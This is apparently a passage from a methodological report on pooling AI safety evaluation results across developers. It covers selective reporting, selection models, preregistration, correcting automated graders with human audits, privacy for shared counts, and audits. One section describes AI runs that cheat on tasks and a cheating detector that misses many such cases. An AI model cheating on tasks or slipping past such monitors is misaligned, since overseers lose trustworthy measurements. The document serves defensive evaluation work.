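Suppose five developers each test a model with four equally effective prompts, making 100 attempts with each prompt, and every model's true rate of misbehaviour is 10%. The lowest of a developer's four results will average about 7% by chance. If each developer publishes only that result, the pooled rate will also be about 7%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 9%. The published results will also tend to be closer together than results picked at random, because the lowest of four varies less than a single result. Selective reporting can therefore lower both the pooled rate and the estimate of tau.

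Developers can also choose when to stop improving elicitation. If several stopped just before their models reached a threshold for extra safeguards, such as solving half of a task set, their results would cluster just below 50% and look like agreement.

Examples from psychology show how much selection can inflate pooled results. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of meta-analyses on 15 topics with replications in which many laboratories followed a plan fixed in advance. On average, the meta-analyses found effects nearly three times as large. One meta-analysis of 34 studies put infants' preference for the way adults talk to babies at 0.67 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.76. A later project involving 67 laboratories found 0.35, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.42. Differences in methods may explain some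 of this gap. A larger survey of medicine and psychology found that publication bias was generally mild, so a threefold overestimate is possible for AI but probably not typical.

#### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows each site's estimate against its standard error, with the most precise estimates at the top. Imprecise estimates scatter more widely, so without selective reporting the points form a symmetrical funnel. If sites with small tests tend to withhold bad results, one of the bottom corners is empty.

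A funnel plot with five or ten points rarely shows a clear shape. To be statistically significant, the correlation between the estimates and their standard errors has to reach 0.88 with five sites, or 0.63 with ten. If all developers ran the same number of tasks, their standard errors would be similar and the points would barely form a funnel. For simple success rates, the standard error depends on the rate itself, so the plot can be lopsided even if nobody withheld results.

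#### Selection models

A selection model estimates how much more likely developers are to publish a favourable result than an unfavourable one, and corrects the average accordingly. Suppose developers publish ten equally precise results. Eight are favourable and average 2% misbehaviour, and two are unfavourable and average 20%. The plain mean is 5.6%. If favourable results were four times as likely to be published, each unfavourable one should count four times, which raises the mean to 11%.

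The factor of four is hard to estimate. In this example, the information about unfavourable results comes from just two sites, and if no site had published an unfavourable result, there would be nothing to give extra weight. Three standard corrections did little to bring the 15 psychology meta-analyses closer to the replication results. Li and colleagues suggest that small sets of studies may give unstable estimates of selection.

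*Complete Results* summarizes simulations covering 1,665 conditions. On average, 95% intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time with the ordinary random-effects model, 73% with a selection model with three unknowns, and 80% with RoBMA, which averages over several models of bias. The two corrections clearly help, but even the better one falls well short of 95%. These averages aren't specific to very small groups of sites.

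With five developers, it is better to assume several degrees of selection and show the result for each, as Li and colleagues do in their forecasts. An analyst could report the mean if favourable results were as likely to appear as unfavourable ones, twice as likely, and four times as likely. Readers could then judge which assumption is plausible.

#### Registering tests in advance

Registration addresses the cause of the problem. Before testing, a developer would record the model version, tasks, token budget, scoring rule, number of prompts it will try and date for reporting the result. It could also commit to a stopping rule for elicitation, such as stopping after three consecutive rounds that each improve the score by less than 2 points.

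If developers registered their tests, outsiders would know how many results are missing. Suppose developers register 20 tests of equal size and publish 12, with an average misbehaviour rate of 5%. The average across all 20 must lie between 3% and 43%, depending on the missing eight. This range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but a regulator would know which eight results to ask for.

A developer can register a sensitive test without revealing it by publishing a hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the document. An auditor who later reads the plan can recalculate the hash and confirm that the developer didn't change it. The developer would have to account for every hash, because otherwise it could register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked best. Registration also can't prevent a developer from trying the test privately before deciding whether to register it.

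### When the grader is wrong

Automated graders can agree with people on nearly every answer and still get the rate badly wrong. Suppose a grader flags 120 of 1,000 answers as harmful, or 12%. People then grade another 100 randomly chosen answers, which the automated grader also scores:

| | People: harmful | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 7 | 6 |
| Grader: harmless | 1 | 86 |

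The automated grader and the human graders agree on 93% of the answers, but the automated grader flags 13% of them and the humans flag 8%. An interval calculated from the 1,000 automated grades alone would run from 10% to 14%. It is narrow because there are many grades, but it excludes the true rate of about 8% that the human grades suggest.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-graded sample to correct a large automated one. For a simple rate, the corrected estimate is

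h + λ(G − g).

Here h and g are the rates from human and automated grading in the audited sample, and G is the rate from automated grading in the large sample. The weight λ depends on how strongly the human and automated grades correlate. If they are uncorrelated, λ is 0 and only the human grades count.

In the example the best λ is about 0.48, so the corrected rate is 8% + 0.48 × (12% − 13%), or 7.5%. Its standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 for the human grades alone. Adding the automated grades reduces the error about as much as adding 60 human grades would. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a grader is worth using if its squared correlation with human grades is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Here it is 0.43. Arawjo's software does not make the correction with fewer than 15 human grades, and a safety test for rare behaviour would need many more.

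The correction matters even when agreement is high. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding peaks when agreement is almost perfect. A likely reason is that a very consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one model looks significant.

Auditors also have to read transcripts that the grader did not flag. Suppose the grader flags 100 of 10,000 runs for cheating, and 80 of those do involve cheating. If 1% of the other 9,900 runs also involve cheating, the grader missed 99 cases, more than it caught. An auditor who read 100 unflagged runs would have a 37% chance of finding none of the missed cases. With 300 runs, the chance would fall to 5%. AISI checked its cheating detector against cases people found by hand, and still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

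Developers can share everything needed for the correction as six numbers: the size of the large sample, the number of answers flagged in it, and the four cells of the audit table. The recipient can then apply the same correction to every site and include the extra uncertainty in each standard error.

### What can counts reveal?

Sharing only summary statistics keeps transcripts private, but it can still reveal information about a model. A count of 1 success in 50 on a weapons task shows that the model can do the task. Pooled totals can also reveal a single developer's result. If a regulator publishes 31 successes in 250 attempts for five developers, and later 52 in 300 after a sixth joins, anyone can subtract to find that the sixth developer's model succeeded 21 times in 50.

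Per-task counts reveal more, and competitors can use them to see where a model is weak. Replacing task names with code numbers doesn't hide the tasks from people who already have them. With access to the same model, they could run it on the tasks and match the pattern of successes to the published table.

#### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what a published figure can reveal about any one record. A procedure satisfies it at level ε if changing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For a count, the usual procedure adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1.

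If the record to protect is a single attempt, the cost in accuracy depends on the size of the count:

- For 12 successes in 40 attempts, the noise raises the standard error from 7.2 to 8.1 percentage points.
- For 0 successes in 50, the published figure would be 1 or higher about 18% of the time, which would badly weaken evidence that a capability is absent.
- For a task with ten attempts, the noise is 14 points. Averaged over 40 such tasks it is only about 2 points, so the overall rate survives but the individual tasks are hard to compare.

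The analyst knows the variance of the noise and can add it to each site's sampling variance, so the noise need not inflate tau.

However, developers mostly want to protect their overall result rather than a single attempt. That requires enough noise to hide a change from 0% to 100% at one developer. Such a change would move an average of five developers by 20 points, and at ε = 1 the noise needed to hide it would have a standard deviation of 28 points. For an average of 500 hospitals, the standard deviation would be only 0.3 points. Differential privacy for whole developers is therefore close to useless in a group this small.

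#### Adding up in secret

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn a total without seeing the individual numbers. In a simple version, each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Each submission looks random, but the secret numbers cancel when the coordinator adds everything up.

The total is exact, but the coordinator can't see how much the developers' results differ. Suppose five developers' models succeed 1, 2, 3, 4 and 21 times in 50 attempts each. The coordinator learns only that there were 31 successes in 250 attempts, which would look the same if every model had succeeded about six times. A regulator would miss the model with 21 successes, which matters most, and couldn't calculate tau or a prediction interval.

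Developers could also submit the squares of their counts in the same way. From this second total, 471, the coordinator could calculate that tau is about 16 percentage points. But with so few developers, the coordinator could also work out every result, though not which developer it belonged to, because the only five whole numbers that add up to 31 and whose squares add up to 471 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 21.

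Secure aggregation also makes it harder to notice a typing error or a dishonest figure. With five developers, it would usually be simpler for a government institute to receive the counts in confidence and publish the mean, tau and a prediction interval.

### Checking summaries while transcripts stay private

| Remedy | What it can prevent or reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One test program for all | Differences in tools, budgets and scoring | Faults in the program itself |
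| Independent evaluator with access | Weak elicitation, poor grading, unpublished results | Whatever the developer withholds |
| Random audits | Miscounted and misgraded runs | Runs missing from the records, weak elicitation |
| Planted cases with known answers | Grader error, and bias that every site shares | Unpublished results, errors specific to real cases |

Running the same program at every site, as hospital networks do, removes many accidental differences. But if that program contains a mistake like one site's parsing fault in the 2024 pilot, the mistake can affect every site, and no outlying score would prompt anyone to look for it.

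An independent evaluator can question the test itself, to the extent the developer allows. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a deeper arrangement. For six weeks from early December 2026, staff from the non-profit research lab will work at OpenAI's offices, where they can examine selected internal alignment tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it plans to report which requests OpenAI declined, so readers will know about those gaps in its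 access. If evaluators had similar access at several developers, they could verify the counts each developer submits for pooling.

Random audits need much less access. The developer first publishes a hash of its complete records, so that it can't alter them later without being detected. An auditor picks transcripts at random and reads them on the developer's premises. If 5% of the recorded results are wrong, reading 59 transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the developer has 1,000 transcripts or a million. The same sample can supply the human grades for correcting the automated grader. But the audit wouldn't detect that a model was badly elicited if its results were recorded accurately.

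Planted cases can test either the grader or the whole procedure. To test a grader, an institute could slip 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers into the set it scores. If the grader flags 80 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 5%. These rates will understate the grader's errors on real answers if the planted ones are more blatant.

To test the whole procedure, the institute could give every developer the same reference model, whose success rate it has carefully measured. Suppose that rate is 60% and every developer finds about 45%. Tau would be near zero, but the 15-point shortfall would reveal the shared bias. Developers could then fix their procedures before testing their own models. The institute's 60% might also be too low. A newer model might lose more than 15 points under the same procedure, so the institute would have to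 replace the reference model regularly.
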